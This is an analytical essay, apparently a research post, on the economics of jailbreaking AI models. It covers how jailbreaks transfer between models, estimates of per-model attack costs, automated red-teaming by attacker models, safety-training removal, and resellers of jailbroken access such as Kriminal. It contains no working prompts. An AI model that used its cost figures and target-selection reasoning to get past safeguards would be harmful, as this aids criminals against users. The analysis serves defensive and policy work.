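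There is less evidence on misuse. Timm and colleagues compared how much individual jailbreak techniques raised the success rate on Grok and Gemini. They show three techniques that helped consistently on both models and in every domain, and three whose effect varied with the model or domain. They couldn't make the same comparison for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, on which no universal jailbreak worked.

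Xu and colleagues use an index from the study of market concentration to measure how broadly an attack works across models. They square each model's share of the attack's total success and add up the squares. With ten models, the index is 0.10 if all are equally vulnerable and 1 if the attack works on only one. Their 13 methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16. An attack that worked equally well on six of the ten models and never on the rest would score about 0.17, so none of the methods was specific to one or two models.

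### Why models from different companies share flaws

Common ancestry has the clearest effect. Many products start from the same base model, which each company then trains further. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the internal representations of a base model predict which jailbreaks will work on an unfamiliar descendant. For models derived from one version of Llama 2, the predictions were right at least about 75 percent of the time.

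Similar training data is a more obvious possible reason that attacks transfer, since companies draw on much of the same internet data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 150 small models of a billion parameters each. They trained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two versions of each model with separate runs of the same safety training. They then measured how often each version complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The correlation was 0.984 between two versions of the same original model, 0.811 between models trained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data.

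Retraining from scratch on identical data therefore made much more difference than changing the data. The most successful of 91 attack templates remained the most successful on only 27 percent of models from a new run, compared with 67 percent when only the safety training was repeated. The data affected how often a model broke but had little effect on which prompts broke it.

Even the lowest correlation, 0.779, is high, partly because all these models had the same safety training, which competing companies' models would not. Another reason is that some jailbreaks are stronger than others, and some requests are easier to refuse. Nobody has repeated the experiment with large commercial models, so it is mainly useful for showing that sharing a base model matters more than sharing training text.

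Companies also train models on the outputs of other models. Angell and colleagues tested this with three pairs of models from different families, training one model in each pair on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks developed on the trained model then worked better on the model that had supplied the answers. The answers contained nothing harmful, so a company that trains on a competitor's outputs could copy its model's weaknesses along with its strengths and be unable to see them in the data.

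A shared filter would have a similar effect. Any developer can download the LlamaGuard filter and put it in front of a model. Cai and colleagues found that one version, when given only the prompt, caught 71.6 percent of the attacks that one automated method produced against a Llama model. If two companies used that version, the same 28.4 percent of those attacks would get past it at both, and whether they then worked would depend on each company's model.

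Transfer can also help defenders. Cai and colleagues let small, cheap models answer a prompt first and had a filter inspect their answers. For two kinds of automated attack, this reduced the share of attacks the filter missed by an average of 32.4 percent, although results varied widely.

### What shared exam mistakes show about safeguards

The largest study of correlated errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers ordinary mistakes. It compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

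Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The 60 percent figure would be a poor estimate of *r* because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas *r* depends on how often the two fail together in the first place. Exams also don't test refusal training, filters or account checks. The exam errors of the most accurate models are converging, but their safeguards don't seem to be. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, and scores on a difficult science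 test did little to explain such differences.

### A rough value for *r*

To estimate *r*, an analyst needs to know whether each attack worked on each model. Totals for each model are not enough. Of FAR.AI's 500 expert-made candidates, 385 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The number that worked on both could be from 116 to 231, so *r* could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.51.

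Suppose testers try the same 100 attacks on two models, and 30 succeed against each. If the results were unrelated, about nine attacks (30 percent of 30) would succeed against both. If the same attacks always worked on both models, all 30 would. Suppose the table shows 16. That is seven more than expected by chance, out of a possible 21 (30 − 9), so *r* is 7 ÷ 21, or about 0.33.

When the models fall at different rates, the analyst can use the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no data:

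*r = (q − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *q* is the share of attacks that break both models, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares that break each one. If *p₁* and *p₂* differ, *r* stays below 1 even when every attack that breaks the stronger model also breaks the weaker one. This is why *r* cannot exceed 0.51 in the FAR.AI example.

The success rates that Xu and colleagues publish for 13 methods allow a real attempt. If a method counts as breaking a model when it succeeds on at least 20 percent of requests, the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash are:

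| | Breaks Gemini | Does not break Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks Claude** | 4 | 1 |
| **Does not break Claude** | 3 | 5 |

The formula gives an *r* of 0.41. The same procedure gives 0.69 for OpenAI's o1-mini paired with Claude and 0.51 for o1-mini paired with Gemini. The three pairs average 0.54. At that value, about three of the 13 methods should break all three models, and three do.

That agreement depends heavily on the cut-off for counting a method as successful. If a method has to succeed on half the requests, *r* for Claude and Gemini drops from 0.41 to −0.12. Correlating the success rates directly, without any cut-off, gives 0.04. Thirteen methods are too few to settle the matter, so an analyst should work with a range, and 0 to about 0.75 would be reasonable for these three models. For two products with the same base model and similar safeguards, *r* is probably much closer to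 1.

### Errors that push the estimate up or down

Mixing easy attacks with hopeless ones makes *r* too high. Suppose half the attacks never work on anything, while each of the others has a 60 percent chance of working on each of two models, independently. Then 30 percent of all attacks work on each model and 18 percent work on both, so the formula gives an *r* of 0.43, even though the attacks that can work succeed or fail independently on each model. This effect is probably common, because in *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a test of models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the prompt explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model did. It helps to leave out attacks that no serious attacker would use and to calculate *r* separately for each kind of harm.

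Chance has the opposite effect and hides some of the real overlap, because a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Chang and colleagues correct for this by giving each model the same prompt 20 times and measuring how well its own results agree, which is its reliability. They then divide the correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the measured correlation is 0.4 and each model's reliability is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.5.

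Many studies include too many models from the same family. The 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested come from only three families, so an average over all pairs would overstate how similar unrelated models are. Using one model from each family, or giving each family equal weight, reduces the problem.

Tests on open-weight models usually leave out the filters and account checks that surround a hosted service. Xu and colleagues, for example, measured transfer only to three open-weight models. Hosted services will have less in common than the bare models if companies run different filters, but may have more in common if companies share one. A reliable estimate therefore requires testing the complete service that an attacker would face.

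Old public attacks can also give misleading results. If one company has blocked the exact wording of a prompt and another hasn't, the table shows a difference, even though a reworded version might work on both models. Rewording public prompts before the test, as FAR.AI did, reduces this problem.

Angell and colleagues found that lenient grading also greatly exaggerates transfer, because weak automated judges often count an answer as a success if the model didn't refuse, even when the answer contains nothing harmful.

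Finally, the rows of the table should match how the attacker works. A table of unchanged prompts measures transfer, so it best represents someone who copies a jailbreak and tries it everywhere. An attacker who tailors each attempt is better represented by a table like that of Xu and colleagues, who ran each method afresh against every model. A method can succeed on two models with different prompts, so the two kinds of table can give quite different values of *r* for the same pair of models.

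## Estimating the extra cost of tailoring an attack to each model

When an attack on one model fails on the next, the attacker can often adapt it instead of starting from nothing. Attacking *m* models in this way costs

*F + m·a*

Here *F* is the set-up cost, mostly for a reusable toolkit, and *a* is the cost per model of finding a version of the attack that works, including accounts and queries. *m* includes the first model, since it needs tailoring too.

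An analyst can separate the two costs by comparing the total cost of breaking different numbers of models. If a team spends $15,000 to break one model and $25,000 to break three, the two extra models cost $10,000, so the cost per model, *a*, is $5,000 and the fixed cost, *F*, is $10,000.

The cost *a* differs from model to model. Measured costs range from about $100 to more than $14,200, so adding up a separate figure for each model is often better than multiplying an average by *m*. Some attempts also fail. If each attempt works with probability *p* and the attacker keeps trying, tailoring costs *a ÷ p* on average for each model broken. For example, if a $500 attempt works one time in four, each success costs $2,000 on average.

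Before starting, an attacker who wants to make money compares the total expected gain with the full cost, *F + m·a*. Once the attacker has spent *F* on a toolkit, attacking another model is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the cost of tailoring the attack to that model. Having a toolkit can therefore make some attacks worthwhile that would not have justified building it.

### Why effort per target is a handicap

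*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares two criminals, Carl and Klara. Carl's attacks are scalable, meaning that his costs less than double when the number of victims doubles. Klara's are non-scalable because she puts work into every victim, so twice as many victims cost her twice as much. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on Herley's talk about the paper, gives phishing as an example of a scalable attack, because ten million fraudulent emails cost hardly more to send than five million.

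Herley took his numbers from a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose Carl ran it and just covered his costs. If Klara spends one hour on each target and values her time at the minimum wage, the same $2,800 pays for 386 attempts, so Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people.

Each attacker's revenue is the number of people reached (*N*), times the share who fall for the attack (*Y*), times the average value of a victim (*V*). To earn as much as Carl for the same outlay, Klara needs

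*(Y<sub>Klara</sub> ÷ Y<sub>Carl</sub>) × (V<sub>Klara</sub> ÷ V<sub>Carl</sub>) ≥ N<sub>Carl</sub> ÷ N<sub>Klara</sub>*

Personal attention does raise the success rate. In an experiment Herley cites, 72 percent of people fell for personalised phishing emails and 16 percent for generic ones. But that is only 4.5 times as many, so Klara's victims would still have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as Carl's.

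Klara has more room to improve on spam than on phishing, because so few people respond to spam. At the response rate that Herley quotes for pharmaceutical spam, 350 million emails produce 28 sales. Klara would need 28 sales from her 386 targets, or about 7 percent, which a good salesperson might manage, but she would earn only the minimum wage.

Competition from mass attacks makes Klara's position worse over time. They flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers the price of both, while an hour of her work costs as much as before. She does better to look for the few people who are worth far more than average, but she has to be able to identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to suit this strategy, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have more than the average.

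Carl can't easily copy her methods. Each of his emails earned $0.000008, so even if personalising them multiplied his success rate by 4.5, each would earn less than $0.00003 more. Any human effort costs more than that. Herley concluded that a scalable attack has to be automated from end to end.

In a later paper Herley argued that any cost that rises in proportion to the number of targets makes an attack non-scalable. That rule is too strict for AI models, though it is sensible for two billion internet users. There may be only five or twenty models worth attacking, and each successful attack can expose all of a model's users. A better test is how large *m·a* is compared with *F*. If *F* is $10,000 and *a* is $100, going from five models to ten raises the bill from $10,500 to $11,000, or by 5 percent. If *a* is $5,000, the bill rises from $35,000 to $60,000, or by 71 percent. The first attacker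 is in nearly the same position as Carl, and the second is much closer to Klara.

### Weakest links and total effort

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, pointed out that most people on the internet have weak links in their security, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. They noted that this doesn't fit what security specialists often say, that a system is only as strong as its weakest link.

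They explained the difference by the attacker's need to profit on average. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, so knowing the name will occasionally open an account. The attack looks easy for any one of those people, but an attacker who doesn't know in advance who they are has to find out the names of a great many dogs. For a million users, that costs far more than the accounts are worth. Someone who attacks a whole population has to overcome the sum of everybody's defences, so many attacks lose money even though plenty of profitable victims exist.

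In a many-target attack on AI systems, one badly protected model saves the attacker only the cost of tailoring an attack to that model, and exposes only that model's users. The weakest-link view is still correct for any-one misuse. Attackers can also choose targets more easily among AI models than among dog owners, because the list of popular models is short and public.

### Attackers who avoid new work

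If new attacks are expensive to develop, attackers should keep using old ones for as long as they work. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) tested this in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, using attacks that Symantec's security software had recorded on more than a million computers. They studied exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a particular flaw in a program.

In their model, an attacker pays a large sum for each new exploit and very little to keep an old one running. The old exploit earns less as people install updates, so the attacker does best to wait until its income has fallen far enough before paying for a new one. A second exploit for the same version of a program is an especially poor investment, because it reaches almost no computers that the first one can't.

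Allodi and colleagues compared the flaws used in pairs of attacks on similar computers. For every type of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw as the first. Even when the two attacks came 1,000 days apart, they used the same exploit about 20 percent of the time. The paper also cites earlier work in which web attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

Internet Explorer was only an apparent exception. Attackers often used two different flaws in the same version of the browser, but one pair of flaws accounted for the whole effect. When Allodi and colleagues examined the published exploits for this pair, they found that the second was a rearranged copy of the first with new variable names. The second exploit took almost no work to make, so *a* was close to zero and even a work-averse attacker had no reason to do without it.

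The data come from one security company and are from 2013 or earlier. Besides reluctance to work, another possible explanation is that very few people could write good exploits and those few were busy. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely, because several sellers were competing on underground markets at the time. Which explanation is right makes little difference to an estimate of *a*, since a shortage of skilled people would also make new exploits expensive.

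Attackers of hosted AI models probably can't stay idle for as long. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that an update can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of vulnerable computers. The provider of a hosted model can instead fix a weakness for every user at once. After each fix, the attacker has to incur some or all of *a* again, so an estimate for a long campaign should count fixes as well as models.

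### When malware authors turned to Macs

For years criminals wrote malicious software for Windows and mostly ignored Macs. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used a simple model to predict when this would change. He assumed that every Windows computer runs antivirus software that stops a share *d* of attacks, that no Mac does, and that all computers are equally valuable to the attacker.

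Let *f* be the share of computers that run Windows. An attack on Windows then succeeds on *(1 − d)·f* of all computers and an attack on Macs on *1 − f*. The two are equally attractive when

*(1 − d)·f = 1 − f*

which gives *f = 1 ÷ (2 − d)*. Macs become the better target once their share exceeds

*(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)*

If antivirus software stops 80 percent of attacks, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17 percent.

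The first large outbreak came sooner than that. In April 2012, when Macs made up about 11 percent of computers, a malicious program called Flashback infected around 700,000 of them, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). The 11 percent figure is uncertain. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* put the share at roughly 7 percent worldwide and just over 10 percent in the United States. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) reported shares of 11.7 to 17.6 percent in some countries, based on website visits, so Macs may already have passed the threshold in a few places.

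O'Donnell's explanation was that antivirus software had improved more than he expected. Andy Greenberg, in a 2012 Forbes article that MacSurfer reproduced, put a detection rate of 93 percent into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5 percent, which Macs had passed years earlier. A rate of about 88 percent would give 11 percent. O'Donnell told Computerwoche that 90 percent detection implies a threshold of about 6 percent, but his formula gives 9. Small changes in *d* move the threshold so much that almost any date could be made to fit afterwards, and one outbreak is not much of a test.

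The model also leaves out the effort and expense of switching, as O'Donnell acknowledged. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that writing for a new system means learning new skills and acquiring new software. Antti Tikkanen of the security company F-Secure added that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware for hundreds or thousands of dollars, while anyone attacking Macs had to build their own tools. These obstacles should have kept criminals away from Macs even after the threshold was reached, but Flashback appeared before then.

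One likely reason is that this attack needed less new work than most. Flashback used a flaw in Java, a system for running the same programs on different kinds of computer. Oracle, which owns Java, had already published a fix, but Apple took another 48 days to release its own. The attackers could therefore use a published flaw in a component that Macs shared with Windows, instead of having to discover an unknown one in Apple's system.

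O'Donnell's formula is easy to extend to AI systems that all have some protection. If attacks succeed at rate *q₁* on the larger system and *q₂* on the smaller, the smaller one becomes the better target when its share of users exceeds *q₁ ÷ (q₁ + q₂)*. Dziemian and colleagues reported success rates of 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, and with no other systems to attack, Gemini would be the better target with as little as 6 percent of the users.

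This assumes the attacker has to choose between the two systems. An attacker who can adapt an attack cheaply will attack both, and will include the smaller one as soon as its users bring in more than *a*. A low tailoring cost therefore removes most of the protection a system gets from being small.

### What makes tailoring cheaper

In the Flashback and Internet Explorer cases, *a* was low because two targets had something in common. A market in attack tools also lowers *a*, since one person's work can serve many buyers. The first construction kit for Mac malware went on sale in 2011, although Tikkanen saw no real market for such tools a year later. A criminal who buys access to an AI model that somebody else has jailbroken doesn't need to do any tailoring.

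Language models can lower *a* even when the targets have little in common, because the model adapts the attack to each one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that criminals have had to choose between tailoring attacks to a few targets, like Klara, and reaching many targets with a generic attack, like Carl. Language models may let them tailor attacks to many targets.

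Their starting point is a simple formula:

*value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*

Someone has to study a program to find a flaw in it, however few people use it. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with ten million, but not 1,000 times easier. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software, and programs with few users have been fairly safe even when they were badly written.

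To see whether this would last, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $1.35 per extension and $90 per serious flaw.

Carlini and colleagues judged that this was still too expensive to be profitable, but it may have been close. The three extensions had fewer than 3,000 users between them, so an attacker would have needed to earn at least 9 cents per user to recover the $270. Herley cites a market in which criminals paid 10 to 18 cents for each hijacked computer in developed countries. A flaw in a browser extension usually gives an attacker less than full control of a computer, and the 9 cents doesn't include checking the reports or writing a working exploit. Still, the shortfall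 was a matter of cents per user, and far more capable models have come out since.

In another experiment, which is closer to tailoring, Carlini and colleagues set up five web server programs in four programming languages and assumed that the attacker had already broken in. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same instructions each time, which were to change the program so that it would leak its users' passwords. The model found and altered the right code in all five on the first attempt, although it failed to restart one. Any competent programmer could have made these changes to one server, but it would be very hard to write a single conventional program that made them on all five.

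Prices have also fallen quickly. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was better at finding passwords in a collection of old emails than the original GPT-4 and cost less than a hundredth as much. If the cost of tailoring fell by the same factor, it would drop from $5,000 to less than $50.

### Why the strongest safeguards remain expensive to break

A language model may be worse at attacking AI models than at attacking browser extensions or web servers, because AI models have safeguards that respond to what the attacker writes and the other targets don't. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models get past such safeguards, using more than 600 pairs of models in which one attacked the other.

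In the experiment, 22 open-weight models with their safety training removed attacked 29 targets. The attacking model wrote a prompt, read the target's answer and a grade for it, and tried again, up to 25 times for each of 50 harmful requests. This is a direct form of automated tailoring, because the attacker adjusts each new attempt to the target's earlier answers.

More capable models were better attackers. They were also harder targets, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge and reasoning test. Their typical curve is

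*log-odds of success = 1.73 × (log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score) − 0.79*

where the log-odds of *x* is the natural logarithm of *x ÷ (1 − x)*. When the two models have equal scores, the attack succeeds on 31 percent of requests. An attacker that scores 80 percent succeeds on about 71 percent of requests against a target that scores 60 percent. If the scores are the other way round, the success rate is about 8 percent. If failed attacks were worth repeating and each run were independent, the stronger attacker would need 1.4 runs per success and the weaker one 13, so the same method would cost about nine times as much. The real difference is probably larger, because some requests go on failing however often the attacker repeats them.

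This favours the providers of the best hosted models. An attacker who wants to automate the work needs a model that won't refuse, which usually means an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted ones. The advantage is temporary, because each new open-weight model is better at attacking than the last, and a hosted model that stays in service unchanged will eventually be less capable than the models used to attack it.

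Good safety training can delay this. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to jailbreak than their test scores suggested, even for far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that one reason is unusually strict training, which also made some of these models refuse harmless requests. They also cite work on models trained to jailbreak one particular target, which often do badly against newer targets. For an attacker who relies on such a model, part of the apparent set-up cost is a per-model cost.

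Davies found a much weaker link between test scores and robustness than Panfilov and colleagues did, probably because the two studies covered different ranges of models. Panfilov and colleagues included everything from tiny models to leading ones, and capability matters a great deal over that range. Leading models have similar scores, so the scores explain less of the difference in robustness between them.

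FAR.AI's tests also suggest *a* is still high for the best-protected models. Its testers had already spent *F* on a toolkit that broke Grok and Gemini, but still found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5 with about $1,200 worth of work, and the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues used nearly always got past Anthropic's filters. Both teams had expertise that most criminals lack, so part of the true cost is in their *F*. For now, an analyst might set *a* at a few hundred dollars for weakly protected models and between about $1,000 and well over $14,000 for the strongest. These figures need frequent revision because better attacking models lower them and better safeguards raise them.

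### A worked example of a many-target attack

Suppose an attacker wants to steal from people who use AI agents. Building the attack costs $10,000 (*F*), and the attacker would steal $20,000 from the users of five agent systems, or $4,000 per system. The five systems either share one design, so the attacker tailors the attack only once, or have five different designs. We assume for now that every tailored attack works.

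| | Tailoring costs $5,000 per design | Tailoring costs $100 per design |
|---|---|---|
| **One common design** | Cost $15,000, profit $5,000 | Cost $10,100, profit $9,900 |
| **Five different designs** | Cost $35,000, loss $15,000 | Cost $10,500, profit $9,500 |

When tailoring is expensive, having five designs instead of one turns a profitable crime into a heavy loss. When it is cheap, having five designs adds only $400 to the attacker's costs, and the attack goes ahead. The attacker breaks even at *a* = $2,000, where tailoring five times uses up the $10,000 that remains after the set-up cost.

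An attacker who already has the toolkit is harder to deter. Because they no longer have to pay *F*, each system is worth attacking as long as tailoring costs less than the $4,000 the attack brings in. If tailoring costs $5,000 per system, the five designs still protect their users. If it costs $3,000, they protect users only from attackers who don't yet have the toolkit.

The protection also depends on how evenly users are spread across the systems. If one of the five systems had 80 percent of the users, it would bring in $16,000. Even with *a* at $5,000, the attacker could tailor the attack to that system alone for $15,000 and make a $1,000 profit. In this example, the protection fails once one system holds more than three quarters of the total value, regardless of how many smaller competitors it has.

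When *a* is low, an attack can be profitable even if most attempts fail. Suppose a $100 attempt works only one time in ten and the attacker keeps trying until one works. Breaking each system then costs $1,000 on average, breaking all five costs $15,000 including *F*, and the attacker still makes $5,000.

Frequent fixes reduce the attacker's profit more. If every attempt works but the providers fix the vulnerability each week, and the attacker needs 20 weeks to collect the $20,000, the attacker has to tailor the attack 100 times instead of five. At $100 each time, tailoring costs $10,000, which eliminates the profit.

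## Predicting which model an attacker will use

An attacker who can choose among several models has reason to pick the one that leaves the largest profit. For each model, the calculation is

*net gain = value of the model's help − price to break it − cost of access − expected cost of getting caught*

The value is what the attacker gains by doing the task with this model instead of without AI. The price to break the model already includes failed attempts, and an attacker who owns a toolkit needs to count only the per-model cost *a*. Access covers accounts, subscriptions and query charges. The expected cost of getting caught is its probability times the loss, so a 5 percent chance of losing $10,000 counts as $500. If the net gain is negative for every model, the attacker will work without AI or give up.

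Suppose one criminal wants help with a scam and another wants to build an exploit for a web browser. With invented numbers, their choices might look like this:

| | Well-protected hosted model | Weakly protected hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to break | $15,000 | $200 | $0 |
| Access or running costs | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Expected cost of getting caught | $500 | $500 | $0 |
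| Value for the scam | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,500 |
| **Net gain from the scam** | **−$12,600** | **$2,200** | **$2,450** |
| Value for the browser exploit | $50,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| **Net gain from the exploit** | **$34,400** | **$4,200** | **−$50** |

The scammer uses the open-weight model, so better safeguards on the two hosted models would make no difference. The exploit writer pays $15,000 to break the best-protected model and still nets far more than with either of the others, because the open-weight model can't do the job and the weakly protected one does it badly. This attacker would switch to the weakly protected model only if breaking the best-protected one cost more than $45,200.

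At that point the crime is worth $5,000 to the attacker instead of $50,000. Displacement therefore doesn't always cancel the benefit of a safeguard. If the harm to victims is roughly proportional to the attacker's gains, forcing the attacker onto a worse model prevents most of that harm.

### When the least protected model is too weak

The least protected model determines the risk only if it can do the attacker's task. This condition can matter a lot, as it does with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack networks.

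Kimi K3 was much less successful than the leading closed models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards switched off. One test covered 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best models turned an average of 20 into exploits that let the attacker run any code, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 managed none, so an attacker who needs that kind of exploit gains nothing from the fact that it costs nothing to jailbreak.

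In a second test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

A model that succeeds one time in ten is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose an attempt to break into a network costs $50 with an open-weight model that succeeds one time in ten, and $100 with a closed model that succeeds seven times in ten. Each successful break-in costs an average of $500 with the open-weight model and about $143 with the closed one. The closed model saves about $357 per network, so jailbreaking it is worth up to $357 to an attacker with one target and up to $35,700 to an attacker with 100. The same safeguard may therefore deter an attacker with one target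 but not an attacker with 100.

The closed model would probably be more attractive to attackers on a real network than in this simulation. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas nine failed attempts on a real company might well alert its staff.

### Open-weight models as a price ceiling

For a task that an open-weight model can do, the most that an attacker should pay to break a hosted model is

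*extra value of the hosted model + cost of running the open-weight model − cost of access to the hosted model − expected cost of getting caught there*

For the scam in the table, this comes to $500 + $50 − $100 − $500, or −$50. The scammer would prefer the open-weight model even if a jailbreak of the hosted one were free.

An open-weight model may refuse harmful requests quite reliably when it is first released. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on Tech Against Terrorism's pilot test of 27 models, ranks Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 as the safest. But two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests. The article also cites work that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1 percent for less than $200. Removing safety training can make a model perform worse, and it is harder to do with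 larger models.

Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but these users can now pay for access to models with the safeguards already removed. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that a startup began hosting open-weight models without safeguards in September 2026, including GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The startup markets the service for security testing and for producing training data. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a home computer, but only one person needs the hardware if others can rent access. Renting requires an account and may leave a record, while someone who runs a smaller model privately avoids both.

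The ceiling depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and recent estimates of that gap differ by task:

- In overall capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on the subject, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- In cyber capability, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.
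- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

CAISI found almost the reverse pattern for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched a model from the previous December overall and one from February on cyber tasks, a lag of about six months overall and four on cyber. Because the estimates differ so much, four to seven months is a sensible range for most purposes, but testing on the particular task is better.

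This lag limits what a jailbreak is worth to a patient attacker. If a leading model would earn the attacker $1,000 a month more than the best open-weight one, and an equally good open-weight model will appear in six months, the jailbreak is worth at most $6,000. To justify spending $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound for the strongest models, the attacker would need to gain almost $2,400 a month. The limit is higher if the same jailbreak will also work on the provider's next model, because the advantage over open-weight models then lasts longer.

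Open-weight models are also cheap to run. UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. The difference was much larger between Claude Opus 4.5 ($12.50) and DeepSeek V4-Pro ($0.28). The open-weight models' safeguards were only a minor obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but complied after a few repeated requests.

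The range of tasks open-weight models can do is growing quickly. In October 2026, three months after Kimi K3 failed on all the Chrome flaws, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The two results aren't an exact measure of progress because they involve different browsers, but an analyst who assumed in July that serious browser exploits required a leading closed model would have had to revise that assumption by autumn.

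### Resale to many buyers

So far each attacker has paid for a jailbreak alone. A reseller pays once and charges many customers, so each buyer's share is

*(F + a) ÷ number of buyers*

plus the cost of the queries and the reseller's profit.

Kriminal, a service advertised as an AI without restrictions, appears to work this way. Its operators claim to have their own model, but ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code of Kriminal's website lists its model suppliers. The main one is the company behind Grok. Llama and a Mistral model handle some specialised work, and customers can also choose Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it. ThreatDown, which belongs to the security company Malwarebytes, published the research on August 19, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok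 with a jailbreak* (2026).

Kriminal's paid plans cost from $12.99 to $99 a month, and a single message costs 10 cents with Grok and 15 cents with Claude. Its website claims more than 2,300 active users, though nobody outside the company has confirmed the number. If it is right, a cyber jailbreak of Grok at FAR.AI's price of $206 would cost about 9 cents per user. Even a $14,200 jailbreak, too expensive for almost any petty criminal buying alone, would cost only a little over $6 per user.

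Whether the reseller can afford it is less clear. According to the same website, Kriminal has handled only 18,400 messages in total, or eight per user. At 10 cents each, those would bring in $1,840, enough for about nine jailbreaks at $206 but far too little for one at $14,200. Subscriptions may bring in more, but Kriminal also has a free plan and has to pay its suppliers. Grok is therefore the engine that the net-gain comparison would predict for a small reseller, but one service is weak evidence, and Grok's ordinary prices may have mattered as much as its safeguards.

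ThreatDown points out that each supplier sees only its part of the business, so the payment company sees a payment and the AI company sees a stream of questions. A fix by one AI company would affect all of Kriminal's customers at once, but Kriminal is already connected to other AI companies and could move those customers together. In such a market, whether and where attackers move depends on a few resellers, and the people who commit the crimes may not know which model they are using.

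A subscription to jailbroken Grok costs $12.99, close to the $20 charged for open-weight models without safeguards. Competition may well keep the prices close, since few people would pay much more for one if the other can do the same work.

Attackers can also buy ordinary access to AI models. Sophos' *AI in the Underground* describes sellers on criminal forums who offer access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes a trade in stolen login sessions. A ban matters less to an attacker who can buy another account, and using somebody else's account may also lower the risk of getting caught.

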